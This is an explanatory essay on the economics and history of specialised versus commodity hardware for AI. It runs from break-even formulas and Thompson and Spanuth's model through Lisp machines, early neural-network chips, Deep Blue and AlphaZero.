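# Whether general-purpose AI will be built on specialised or commodity hardware

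## The kinds of chip and when specialising pays

AI developers can buy commodity chips, which are sold for many uses, or pay for chips whose circuits suit AI and little else. Engineers and forecasters have argued since the 1980s over which choice will lead to general-purpose AI, a system usable across many unrelated tasks. The argument covers whether developers will first build such a system on chips designed for it or on commodity hardware, whether they will later adopt specialised parts for particular functions even where those parts cost more, and how much sensors and other peripheral parts affect the choice.

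The answer depends largely on what "general-purpose AI" means. Today's large language models already qualify in the weaker sense, since one model can answer medical questions, write programs and translate, and the hardware their developers used is documented. The stronger sense is human-level AI, a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. The hardware for such a system can still only be forecast, and the hardware used for language models is relevant but inconclusive evidence.

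In this section, "specialised" refers only to a chip's design and "commodity" only to access, so a chip can be both, although people tend to treat the terms as opposites. A chip is specialised when it does a narrow class of computations well but does others badly or not at all. Hardware is a commodity when anyone can buy or rent it off the shelf, whatever its designers had in mind.

### How narrow the design is

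The central processing unit (CPU), which runs the operating system and nearly every program on a laptop, is at the general-purpose end of the range. Because its designers cannot know what the next program will need, they give much of the chip's area to cache, which is fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits. This leaves room for only a modest number of calculations at once.

Unlike a CPU, a graphics processing unit (GPU), originally made for drawing images, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel server CPU that could do 28 calculations in parallel with an Nvidia GPU that could do 3,584. The GPU's clock ran at about a third of the CPU's speed, and the GPU waited at least six times as many clock cycles for data from its nearest memory, but it could move almost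 ten times as much data per second. A program runs faster on the GPU if it consists of many independent calculations whose data the chip can fetch in advance, and slower if it does not. In Nvidia's own measurements, which the paper reproduces, a GPU ran a plasma physics code 5 times as fast as a CPU did, and AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network, more than 35 times as fast.

On their account, four properties make a calculation suit a specialised chip: it splits into parallel pieces, follows a stable and regular pattern, needs few trips to memory, and tolerates numbers with few digits. Neural networks do well on most of these counts, because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices. So from 2017 Nvidia gave its data-centre GPUs circuits that multiply small matrices in one step. These GPUs still run physics simulations, but part of their silicon is there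 mainly for neural networks.

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is designed for matrix arithmetic and omits most other functions of a general-purpose processor. It is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip with circuits fixed for one kind of job. The review *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (2026) classifies TPUs as ASICs and puts GPUs in a separate class. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), much of a TPU's area goes to on-chip memory and a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours without going through memory between steps. A TPU can run many different neural networks but not general software such as a web browser.

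Some chips are even more specialised, built for a single family of models. The start-up Positron is designing one around the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, according to Cadence, a chip-design software vendor whose customers include Positron. The chip is for inference, which means running a finished model, and not for training, which sets the model's parameters from data.

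The Toronto company Taalas has taken specialisation about as far as it can go. Its HC1 chip holds the parameters of one model, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, in its circuitry. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the company's founder says that a single transistor stores a four-bit parameter and does the associated multiplication, though he keeps the method secret. Users can still adjust the length of text the model takes in and add small sets of extra parameters, but they need a different chip to run a different model.

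A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has no fixed place on this scale, because its owner can rewire its circuits after manufacture. The same part may serve as a dedicated neural-network engine one year and as something unrelated the next. Loukides (2022) points out in *The General Purpose Pendulum* that FPGAs are therefore still standard components, since the factory makes one product for everybody and customers specialise it themselves.

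### Who can obtain it

Anyone can buy some chips and rent others by the hour, while still others never leave the data centres of the company that designed them. A chip's availability is a poor guide to how specialised its design is.

Hardware can be both specialised and a commodity. AMD designed Helios, a rack-sized system of GPUs, specifically for AI, but it is also a commodity. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) names HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among the manufacturers that will offer it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among the customers. Phones are among the easiest products to buy, and they also contain specialised hardware. According to Thompson and Spanuth, general-purpose processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone chip in 2018, and circuits for graphics, motion sensing and neural networks filled much of the remainder.

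A design can also move along the access scale without becoming broader. Google developed the TPU for its own data centres and by 2018 was renting it out through its cloud service. Whether that made the TPU a commodity depends on whether access includes rental or requires purchase. This is a disagreement about definitions, though it is sometimes mistaken for one about technology. Taalas opened its hard-wired Llama to outside developers as a trial service as soon as it announced the chip. In August 2026, AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas and a plan to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with AMD's GPUs (AMD, 2026). If that plan goes through, customers will be able to buy one of the narrowest designs ever made. Conversely, a cloud company could design a CPU, which is a broad design, solely for its own servers.

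So two forecasters, one predicting specialised hardware and the other commodity hardware, can both be right about the same rack of GPUs.

### The break-even volume

Designing a chip is very expensive, but making each unit is comparatively cheap. Whether a specialised chip pays for itself therefore depends on how many its owner needs.

Let F be the design cost, the one-off expense of designing and verifying a chip and preparing it for manufacture. Let p_s be the price of each specialised chip after that, p_g the price of a general one, and s the number of general chips whose work one specialised chip can do. A buyer whose work would fill N specialised chips can pay F + N × p_s for them. The same work on general chips costs N × s × p_g. The specialised route is cheaper when

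N > F / (s × p_g − p_s).

The term in brackets is the saving on each specialised chip, and N is the break-even volume. If the saving is zero or negative, no volume is large enough to break even.

Suppose a specialised chip costs $100 million to design and $20,000 per unit, and does the work of three general chips that cost $10,000 each. Each specialised chip then replaces $30,000 worth of hardware and saves $10,000, so the savings cover the design cost after 10,000 chips. Developers who need more than that spend less overall with the specialised chip, even though each one costs twice as much as a general chip. The question of whether developers will adopt specialised chips that "cost more" is therefore ambiguous, because the price per chip may be higher while the total cost of the job is lower.

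The break-even volume falls to about 3,300 chips at s = 5 and rises to 20,000 at s = 2.5. At s = 2 there is no saving. s has to count the chips replaced on the real job, which may differ a good deal from the ratio of arithmetic speeds. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* gives the case of a company that runs a language model with 70 billion parameters and has to buy extra GPUs to hold the model in memory, while their arithmetic units sit partly idle. A specialised chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would not reduce the number of extra chips the company needs.

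The formula also shows why a company might design its own chip even if the chip is no more specialised. The economic model *GATE* (2025) puts the price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI GPU, at about $30,000. If a cloud company could have an equally fast chip made for $10,000 (an illustrative figure), s would be 1 and each chip would save $20,000, so even a $500 million design would pay for itself after 25,000 chips. The saving is the margin the supplier would have earned. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists similar motives for cloud companies to make their own chips, namely to rely less on Nvidia and AMD and to have more control over cost and supply. A cloud company's switch to its own chips is therefore evidence about who owns AI hardware, but only weak evidence that AI needs a more specialised design.

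### What a design costs

Published estimates of F vary widely. The best-known come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* reports that IBS puts F at about $40 million for a chip in the older 28-nanometre process and up to $590 million at 3 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives the estimate for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip as $725 million, including about $314 million for software and about $154 million for verification.

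There are good reasons to treat these numbers as upper limits. ETNews describes its figures as maximum costs. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* found that IBS's estimate for the 16/14-nanometre generation dropped from about $310 million in its 2014 chart to $106 million in its 2018 chart. The same article argues that companies reuse circuit blocks, test programs and software from one generation to the next, and spread the cost of a new architecture over a family of products. Actual spending can be much lower. An industry executive told the magazine that Innovium, a start-up later sold to Marvell for $1 billion, built its first chip with $150 million. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic says that Taalas, the company he runs, spent $30 million on its first product. Still, Semiconductor Engineering accepts the headline figures as the right order of magnitude for leading-edge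 designs.

In the worked case above, a design cost of $30 million would lower the break-even volume to 3,000 chips, and one of $725 million would raise it to 72,500. A company filling large data centres with AI chips could reach even the higher volume, but a university department could not reach 3,000. Loukides likewise writes that chip design has been open to firms that sell chips and to firms like Amazon and Google that can use very large numbers themselves, and he wonders whether better design tools will let smaller firms in. AI models that help with design may also lower the design cost.

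*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes an inference chip with the model's parameters built in, puts the one-off cost at $250 per chip for a run of 10,000 and $2.50 for a run of a million. These figures cover only the masks, the stencils that print the circuits, which the paper prices at about $2.5 million. ETNews reports a ceiling of $40 million for a complete design in that generation of chip, which would raise the one-off cost per chip to $4,000 and $40. The proposal looks sound at consumer volumes under either assumption. At 10,000 units, however, a $40 million design would make the paper's total of $314 for a chip with a small model far too low.

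### When the general chip catches up

The break-even formula compares two chips on a single day. General chips improve, however, and a finished specialised design does not. If the general chip offers a fraction g more performance each year for the same price, its successor matches the specialised chip when (1 + g)^t = s, that is, after

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

A tenfold lead lasts about 5.7 years if general chips improve by 50% a year, and about 30 years if they improve by 8%. A threefold lead lasts about 2.7 years at the faster rate and 14 years at the slower one.

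The commercial advantage ends sooner than the technical one. In the worked case, the specialised chip costs twice as much as the general one, so it is no longer worth ordering once its lead has shrunk from 3 times to 2 times. That takes one year if the general chip improves by 50% a year, and a little over five years if it improves by 8%.

Design time also reduces the lead. Google needed 15 months to develop the first TPU. If general chips improve by 50% a year, a lead of 3 at the start of such a project falls to 1.8 by the time the chips arrive, and in the worked case no volume could then repay the design cost. If general chips improve by 8% a year, the lead is still 2.7 and the break-even volume rises only from 10,000 to about 13,800.

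An owner can restore the lead by designing a successor, but must then pay part of F again. The relevant g is the rate of improvement of the chip the buyer would otherwise have bought. That is the CPU's rate for a company moving off CPUs, but the GPU's rate for a company choosing between its own AI chip and the next Nvidia GPU. A slowdown in CPU progress therefore doesn't strengthen the second company's case for building its own chip.

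### Thompson and Spanuth's model

Thompson and Spanuth built improvement into the comparison from the start. They consider a user who, for the price of one specialised chip, could buy a series of general ones, each better than the last. Over the T years that this series would last, the specialised chip delivers constant performance and the general chips deliver performance that grows at the continuous rate r = ln(1 + g). The specialised chip wins if its total output over the period is larger:

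∫₀ᵀ P_s dt ≥ ∫₀ᵀ P_u e^(rt) dt,

where P_s is the specialised chip's performance and P_u that of the general chip at the outset. Solving the integrals, and writing s for the ratio P_s / P_u, gives

s ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips as they improve, as a multiple of their initial performance, and a specialised chip has to beat that average.

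The length T depends on price. If a user keeps each general chip for m years, then T is m times the ratio of the specialised price to the general one. The economists assume that both kinds cost the same amount κ to produce, that a general chip carries a further κ as its share of fixed costs, and that sellers add the same markup to both. The design cost enters as F/N per specialised chip, so

T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κN)).

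A small production run makes a specialised chip more expensive, which lengthens T and gives general chips time to pull ahead. They used κ = $50, F = $30 million and m = 4 years. For g they used price data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which the performance per dollar of microprocessors improved by 48% a year in 2000–2004 and by 8% a year in 2008–2013. The table gives their thresholds and the value of T that the last formula implies for each.

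| Speed-up (s) | Chips needed at 48% a year | Implied T | Chips needed at 8% a year | Implied T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83,000 | 16 years | 15,000 | 82 years |
| 10 | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 46 years |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 17 years |

When general chips were improving fastest, a specialised chip with a market of 83,000 units was worth developing only if it was a hundred times faster than a general chip. Some years later, a specialised chip with a market of about the same size was worth developing if it was only twice as fast.

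The exact volumes are less reliable. The low thresholds at 8% hold only if the specialised chip stays in service for 17, 46 or 82 years, which no data-centre chip will. The comparison also sets a single specialised chip against a succession of general chips, which suits Thompson and Spanuth's base case, the owner of a personal computer. An AI company runs thousands of chips at once and cares about their combined output, so the simpler formula suits it better. With Thompson and Spanuth's prices, that formula gives thresholds of roughly 3,000 chips for a hundredfold speed-up, 32,000 for tenfold and 200,000 for twofold. Very fast designs are therefore easier to justify than in their table for 8%, and marginal ones harder.

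They build on the model to make a larger argument about the computer industry. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a specialised calculator chip. Intel instead made a programmable chip that other customers could use for other things. Sales of general chips then paid for better general chips, which attracted more buyers. Home electric motors, by contrast, became more specialised. In the 1910s the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal motor that a household could attach to one appliance after another, but motors did not improve fast enough for one design to suit both a fan and a blender, so manufacturers eventually fitted a different motor to each machine.

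Thompson and Spanuth argue that computing has begun to specialise, as motors did. As general chips improve more slowly, users with large and suitable workloads switch to specialised ones. Makers of general chips then have fewer sales to pay for the next generation, so progress slows further and more users switch. This divides computing into a fast lane of applications with their own hardware, including deep learning, and a slow lane of everything else. They place databases in the slow lane because their calculations arrive unpredictably and are risky to run in parallel, along with small communities such as climate modellers, who need too few chips to justify a specialised design. A third group has enough total demand but is too scattered to order a chip jointly, though cloud companies can help by financing one and renting it out. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) make the same central argument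 in a shorter version published in *Communications of the ACM*.

The economists have evidence for each link in the chain. The number of firms with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to 4 by 2014–2016. Intel's fixed costs rose from 60% to more than 100% of its variable costs in a decade. Among supercomputers newly entering the list of the world's 500 most powerful, the share with specialised processors grew by three percentage points a year. But this evidence does not separate the effect of the feedback from other causes. The economists name physical limits on shrinking transistors as perhaps the most important outside cause of the slowdown, and those limits would have slowed general chips even if every customer had stayed.

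The thesis predicts that AI will move away from CPUs, and that prediction has held up well. But its definition of specialised chips already includes GPUs. Whether AI stays on GPUs that anyone can buy or moves to narrower designs is a separate question, which depends on how fast GPUs improve and how many chips individual companies need.

### Costs outside the formula

Electricity costs favour the specialised chip if it uses less power for the same work. In the earlier worked example, if every chip draws 700 watts around the clock, replacing three general chips with one specialised chip saves 1,400 watts. At about €125 per megawatt-hour, a Swiss price quoted in *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025), this saves roughly €1,500 a year. If a euro is counted as a dollar, four years of these savings would lower the break-even volume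 from 10,000 chips to about 6,200. Fewer chips also need less cooling, power equipment and networking, which *GATE* lists among the extra costs of large installations.

For small users the effect can be too weak to matter. The same study of heterogeneous architectures compared a consumer GPU with an FPGA card that cost $1,500 more. Running at full load all year, the FPGA saved about €260 in electricity, so it would have taken about six years to recover the price difference, by which time most owners would have replaced both.

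The cost of rewriting software usually favours general chips. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting a program for new hardware at $11 a line. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the design cost, which is minor, but the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would add about $500 million. IBM, Sony and Toshiba discontinued their Cell processor three years after its first major application, the PlayStation 3 in 2006, partly because programmers found it so hard to use. However, a company that has already rewritten its code for a specialised chip has a reason to keep using it even if general chips start to improve quickly again, because switching back would mean rewriting the code again.

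Code that the new chip cannot run also adds expense. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* notes that when important operations have to fall back on a CPU or GPU, the owner pays for two sets of hardware. If a specialised chip speeds up 90% of a job tenfold and leaves the other 10% unchanged, the whole job runs only about 5.3 times faster, and the break-even formula should use that lower figure.

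Delay is also a reason not to specialise, and a stronger one the faster general chips improve. Google needed 15 months for the first TPU, which was a good result. When engineers find a fault in a finished chip, they must order new masks, run new wafers through the factory and package the chips again, which takes a few months according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*. Intel went through six such revisions before it could ship its Ice Lake server processor, and twelve on its successor, Sapphire Rapids, without reaching volume shipment. A company that wants to be first to human-level AI may care more about losing those months than about any saving per chip. This is a reason to expect the first such system to run on hardware its developers already have, with more specialised chips arriving once the workload changes less.

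The risk that algorithms will change is the hardest cost of a specialised chip to estimate. A design earns back its cost only through the chips its owner can use before that happens. A company that needs 10,000 chips to break even and installs 4,000 a year needs its algorithms to remain suited to the chip for two and a half years. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* ties the viability of ASICs closely to stable workloads and high volume for this reason. The risk is reduced somewhat because researchers also adapt their algorithms to the chips they have, an effect later called the "hardware lottery".

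FPGAs offer some protection against changing applications because they can be reprogrammed. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) compared them with ASICs over a succession of applications, measuring carbon emissions from manufacture and use. In one of its comparisons for neural networks, the ASIC had the smaller footprint only when the volume exceeded about 90,000 units and the hardware served fewer than five applications in turn. Carbon is an imperfect proxy for cost because it leaves out engineers' salaries, but cost also favours ASICs at high volume and FPGAs when applications change often.

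Taalas takes specialisation to its extreme by making each chip for a single model, and it tries to limit the expense of doing so. Only two of the HC1's metal layers differ from one model to the next, so most of the design cost is shared, and the company promises working cards for a new model in two months. A Taalas executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs a hundred times as much as a customised chip for it. By that ratio, the chip for a model that cost $1 billion to train would add about $10 million. That smaller expense can be recovered over fewer chips, but it has to be recovered within the model's working life, which may be short.

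Most of the evidence that this works comes from the seller, Taalas, which ran the HC1 tests itself. Bajic reports speeds nearly ten times those of the best competing hardware, at a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power. He concedes that the coarse number formats in this first version somewhat lower the quality of the model's answers. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) describes the HC1 as a test chip, and the model inside it is small. Bajic planned a version with a frontier language model for the winter of 2026.

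## 1980 to 2000: Lisp machines, neural-network chips and chess computers

General-purpose processors improved by roughly 50% a year for much of the 1980s and 1990s. At that rate, a specialised chip soon loses its lead under the catch-up formula. Several groups still built specialised machines for AI. Their history only partly supports the usual conclusion that commodity hardware always catches up.

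In that moral, "commodity hardware" means mass-market computers with general-purpose processors, and "specialised" again refers to the hardware's design, not to who could buy it. Lisp machines and the chips in IBM's chess computer were both specialised, although anyone with enough money could buy a Lisp machine and IBM never sold its chess chips.

### Lisp machines

In the 1970s and 1980s most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that treats both programs and data as lists of symbols. A Lisp variable can hold a whole number at one moment and a piece of text the next, so before adding two variables a computer has to check that both hold numbers, and of what kind. On an ordinary processor those checks required extra instructions, which could make a simple addition take five times as long. Leaving them out risked errors that nobody would notice. *The Lisp Machine*,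 a 1991 paper defending Lisp machines by Withington, an employee of the manufacturer Symbolics, gives the example of adding 2,147,483,647 to itself. A C program gave −2, while Lisp gave the correct 4,294,967,294.

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory began to design a computer that checked data types in hardware. Symbolics, which several of them helped to found in 1980, sold the best-known version. Every word in the memory of its 3600 series carried a tag, a few bits that recorded the type of data it held. *Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) explains that the processor read the tags while it was adding, so the check took no extra time. If the operands were of an unusual type, or the sum was too large for one word, the hardware passed the job to a software routine.

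The tags also helped with garbage collection, the automatic reclaiming of memory from objects that a program no longer uses. Lisp programs constantly create and drop objects, and searching all of memory for the unused ones can halt a program. Symbolics' memory hardware tracked references to objects as the processor loaded and stored them. The software could then find unused objects quickly, and it looked first among the short-lived ones.

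Moon, a Symbolics engineer, measured the benefit by comparing machines whose processors took the same time per basic step. On a Lisp benchmark, the Symbolics 3640 was 1.75 to 3.9 times as fast as a VAX 11/780, a popular computer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), depending on which version of Lisp the VAX ran. It was 2.1 times as fast as the Motorola 68020, a microprocessor found in cheaper workstations. On a Fortran benchmark, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the Symbolics machine. The VAX and the 68020 ran Lisp with error checks switched off, so the Lisp figures understate the Symbolics machine's advantage for anyone who wanted the checks.

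However, Moon had scaled the 68020 down on paper from 16 to 10 megahertz to make the steps equal. Buyers got the chip at its full speed, which reduces the lead from 2.1 to about 1.3. Moon also conceded that conventional processors would always be a couple of years ahead in speed and price, because a larger market drove their development. At an improvement of 50% a year, two years are worth a factor of 2.25, which is more than the original lead.

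The machines were also expensive. Withington puts the early price at $150,000, for a box that rivalled a VAX in size and power consumption. *Symbolics, Inc*, a history of the company by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, estimates that its machines cost perhaps five times as much as DEC's. Customers got more than a fast processor for the money. The lab's previous computer could address only about 262,000 words of memory, too few for large AI programs, and many people had to share it. A Symbolics machine served one person, could address a gigabyte of memory, and came with programming tools that the company's chief executive claimed made developers ten times as productive. Much of this did not depend on the special processor, and other companies could offer it once memory became cheaper.

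Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. Symbolics led the market, which also included Texas Instruments and Xerox. Graylin and colleagues report that Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Service revenue doubled to $25.5 million over the same period, which offset less than a third of that decline.

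By then Lisp ran fairly well on other computers. A group of American researchers had published a standard version, Common Lisp, in 1984, and start-ups began adapting it to ordinary hardware. Richard Gabriel, one of its designers, writes in *Lisp* that virtually every major computer company had a Common Lisp within four years. Symbolics co-founder Weinreb recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that these versions were not quite as good as Symbolics's but "good enough for most purposes". New workstations from Sun and Apollo ran them on processors that Motorola and others kept making faster and cheaper. The workstations also ran a growing range of Unix software that Symbolics machines could not run. Weinreb says that only one company, ICAD, ever sold a major application that required Symbolics hardware.

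Faster ordinary chips therefore explain part of the decline, but the timing suggests that they do not explain all of it. In 1991 Withington claimed that even companies selling Lisp for the latest workstations admitted that Lisp machines still matched or beat those workstations on Lisp benchmarks. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, Symbolics lost nearly half its product revenue before it lost its lead in speed. Price could explain that, as could a collapse in demand for the kind of AI written in Lisp. Many customers had bought the machines to build expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Weinreb describes a backlash against these systems around 1988, and says that the US defence research agency DARPA, which had paid for many of the purchases, cut its funding.

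Lucid, which sold Lisp for ordinary workstations, provides a rough test of whether users moved to cheaper hardware. If they had, Lucid should have prospered. Its revenue never exceeded about $5 million a year, and it eventually closed. Software brings in less than whole computers do, but revenue this low still suggests that much of the demand disappeared rather than moved elsewhere.

Some of the specialised functions survived in general-purpose chips. Withington notes that several workstation processors had added support for tagged data, as well as sets of registers that worked much like the Lisp machine's fast store for function calls. Symbolics shrank its processor to one or two chips and sold it on $10,000 boards for the Apple Macintosh. Its operating system has outlasted this hardware, and a version released in July 2026 runs on current PC and Apple processors.

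### The Fifth Generation project and the Connection Machine

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry also backed specialised AI hardware, with far more money. Its Fifth Generation project, which started in 1982 and cost more than ¥50 billion over about a decade, developed computers for logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine derives what follows from them. Engineers first built single-user machines comparable to Lisp machines, and later parallel computers with hundreds of processors. The parallel machines worked, but hardly anyone outside the project had programs that needed them. In 1992 the ministry released the project's software for free, and researchers in a follow-on project then ported its main programming language to ordinary Unix computers.

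In the United States, Thinking Machines, a start-up founded in 1983, built the Connection Machine to search large networks of symbolic knowledge. The first model had 65,536 very simple processors, each handling one bit at a time, and some customers controlled it from a Symbolics computer. Most buyers were scientists who wanted to run physical simulations, so the company added floating-point chips to its second model in 1987. For the CM-5 of 1991, it replaced its simple processors with SPARC chips, the same family that Sun used in workstations. It filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994. Thinking Machines had already given up specialised processors by then, so their cost can't be the only reason it failed. The end of the Cold War had also reduced government spending on supercomputers.

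### Neural-network chips

Other engineers were designing chips for neural networks, which learn from examples and need no hand-written rules. Intel announced its ETANN chip in 1989. It stored 10,240 adjustable weights as electric charges, and multiplied by letting each charge control a current. Wires summed the currents without digital arithmetic. Intel claimed the chip could do about 2 billion multiplications and additions a second.

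ANNA, which Bell Labs described in 1991, also computed with analogue circuits but exchanged digital numbers with the rest of the system. It could run a network with more than 130,000 connections to recognise about 1,000 handwritten digits a second. Adaptive Solutions, a company in Oregon, chose a fully digital design for its CNAPS chip. Its 64 small processors ran the same instruction on different data at 25 megahertz, for a peak of 1.6 billion multiply-and-add steps a second.

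In 1989 the Bell Labs group had run a digit-recognition network of similar size on an off-the-shelf signal processor, a type of chip used in telephone and audio equipment. This commodity chip could perform at most 12.5 million such steps a second. It recognised a little over 30 digits a second, so ANNA was about thirty times as fast.

Few people bought or used the specialised chips. The analogue ones were precise to only a few bits, which is usually enough to run a trained network but not to train one, and no two copies behaved exactly alike. An ETANN user had to train a network in software and then correct the weights on the particular chip that would run it. Some particle physicists did use the chip, because they had to decide within microseconds whether a collision was worth recording and ordinary processors were too slow.

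CNAPS had none of the faults of the analogue chips. It was programmable and precise enough to train networks as well as run them. But it did not sell in large numbers as a neural-network chip, and Adaptive Solutions later offered it on a card that sped up Photoshop. This suggests that the problem was a lack of demand more than the chips themselves. Training data was scarce, networks were small, and by the mid-1990s many researchers preferred other learning methods that gave similar results with less computation.

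Even the successful applications would have gained little from so much speed. The 1989 digit reader processed only 10 to 12 digits a second overall, because it spent most of its time finding each digit and scaling it to a standard size. A chip as fast as ANNA would have cut the recognition step from about 33 milliseconds to 1, but made the whole system only about one and a half times as fast. Bell Labs' networks later reached a mass market without ANNA, in machines that by 1998 read several million bank cheques a day.

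General-purpose chips then narrowed the gap. In 1997 Intel added MMX, a set of instructions that work on several small numbers at once, to its Pentium processors. At 200 megahertz such a chip could do up to 800 million multiplications a second, half the rate of CNAPS, and people were already buying Pentiums to run Windows. The MMX circuits were themselves a small specialised part of the chip, meant for sound, pictures and video. CNAPS, however, was built well before there was enough demand for neural networks. If that demand had grown in 1992, CNAPS would have had several good years before the Pentium came near its speed.

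### Deep Blue's chess chips

Chess was an unusual problem for AI because the task never changed and everyone could see who was winning. A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and replies, scores the position at the end of each sequence, and works backwards to find the move with the best guaranteed result. Speed matters a great deal because the number of positions grows about a thousandfold with every four plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

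Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in May 1997, combined general-purpose and specialised hardware. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes 30 general-purpose processors controlling 480 chess chips that Hsu designed. In a typical search of 12 plies, the general-purpose processors handled the first eight in software. The chess chips searched the last four, then followed any exchange of captures to its end so that the machine did not evaluate a position halfway through one. The software examined less than 1% of the positions but covered about two-thirds of the depth, and the team could make that part of the search as selective and complicated as they liked.

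Each chip could play chess on its own. It found moves with an 8-by-8 grid of circuits, one for each square. Every piece of the side to move sent signals along its lines of attack, and the circuits compared squares to pick the most valuable enemy piece under attack. A second round of signals, sent backwards from that square, found the least valuable piece that could capture it. In effect, the grid computed every legal move to output one. This would be very wasteful in software, but on the chip it took no longer than computing a single move, because all the squares worked at the same time.

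Another part of the chip scored the position. A quick estimate, based mainly on the pieces and where they stood, took one clock cycle. A fuller evaluation, which considered features such as king safety and pawn structure, scanned the board column by column in 11 cycles. The chip needed this for only about 15% of positions, because most were too lopsided for the details to matter. Although the chip was thoroughly specialised, the team could still adjust the weight of each feature in software. The designers expected to have made mistakes in these weights, and the team changed them between games against Kasparov.

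Each Deep Blue chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second on about one watt. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work on one position. The complete machine sustained 200 million positions a second, so matching it would take up to 8 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec (1998) writes in *MIPS and megabytes* that a universal computer would need at least 3 million MIPS to imitate Deep Blue at chess. The two figures are compatible if an average position needs about 15,000 instructions, which is plausible because Hsu's 40,000 is a maximum. Moravec rated the machine at a thousand MIPS for anything other than chess. On his numbers, IBM would have needed about 3,000 times as much general-purpose hardware to do without the chips.

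IBM Research took three years to design the first version of the chip, and Hsu then revised it substantially for the 1997 match. The chips were not for sale, and a run of 480 was much too small to repay the design cost in the ordinary way. *AI's Sudden Boil*, another of Moravec's charts, treats chess as the major exception to AI researchers' use of modest computers and attributes the exception to prestige. IBM was paying for a victory, so it did not need each chip to be cheaper than the alternative.

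The chips' playing strength did not come from speed alone. Early in 1997 a hardware fault slowed one of them to about the search speed of the best commercial program on an ordinary PC, but it still won all ten games against two leading PC programs. Hsu warns against taking the rating implied by these results seriously, because his chip repeatedly exploited the same few weaknesses. But the games do show that building so much chess knowledge into the circuits was useful even without a speed advantage, since software that did the same evaluation would have made the PC search far more slowly.

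### Chess after Deep Blue

Hsu calculated that a newly designed successor to Deep Blue, built with the manufacturing process after next, could search about 30 million positions a second on a single chip. He was setting up a company to sell a consumer version, which he thought might let a desktop computer beat the world champion in a formal match as early as 2000. No such chip went on sale, and IBM retired Deep Blue.

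Programs on ordinary PCs reached world-champion level a few years later. In 2002 Deep Fritz, running on a PC with eight processors, drew a match with Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor. Specialised hardware had one more success in 2005, when Hydra, a cluster of PCs with FPGAs for the chess calculations, beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5.5 to 0.5. In 2006 a newer version of Deep Fritz beat Kramnik by four games to two on a machine with two standard Intel processors.

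The 2006 machine searched about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. Three years later Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone and searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10. Better software had made up for most of the difference in hardware, because these programs had become much better at deciding which moves to ignore and at judging the positions they did examine.

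DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, brought specialised chips back to chess in 2017 with AlphaZero. The program started with only the rules and learned by playing itself on 5,000 of Google's TPUs, while a much smaller number of newer TPUs trained its neural network on those games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional programs, it won 28 games and drew the rest. Stockfish ran on a machine with 64 processor threads. Critics objected that the time limits and memory settings had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match under more usual conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

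AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, but used its TPUs to evaluate each one much more carefully. It also learned shogi and Go on the same chips, which would have been impossible on Deep Blue's. DeepMind estimated that the type of TPU AlphaZero used in play was about as fast at evaluating positions as an Nvidia Titan V, a GPU that anyone could buy. Volunteers then reproduced the method as Leela Chess Zero, generating practice games largely on their own GPUs. In 2019, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a leading computer championship. The method had moved from custom TPUs to GPUs on general sale, though not to CPUs, in less than two years.

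A change of algorithm made CPUs competitive again. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu designed a small neural network for shogi that suits an ordinary processor, and Stockfish adopted the idea in 2020. The network's first layer has about 41,000 inputs for each side, each representing a combination of the king's square and another piece's type and square. Nearly all the inputs are zero, and most moves change only a few, so Stockfish keeps the first layer's totals and adds or subtracts a few rows of weights instead of recomputing the whole layer. The remaining layers are tiny and use small whole numbers, which a CPU can process many at a time with descendants of the MMX instructions.

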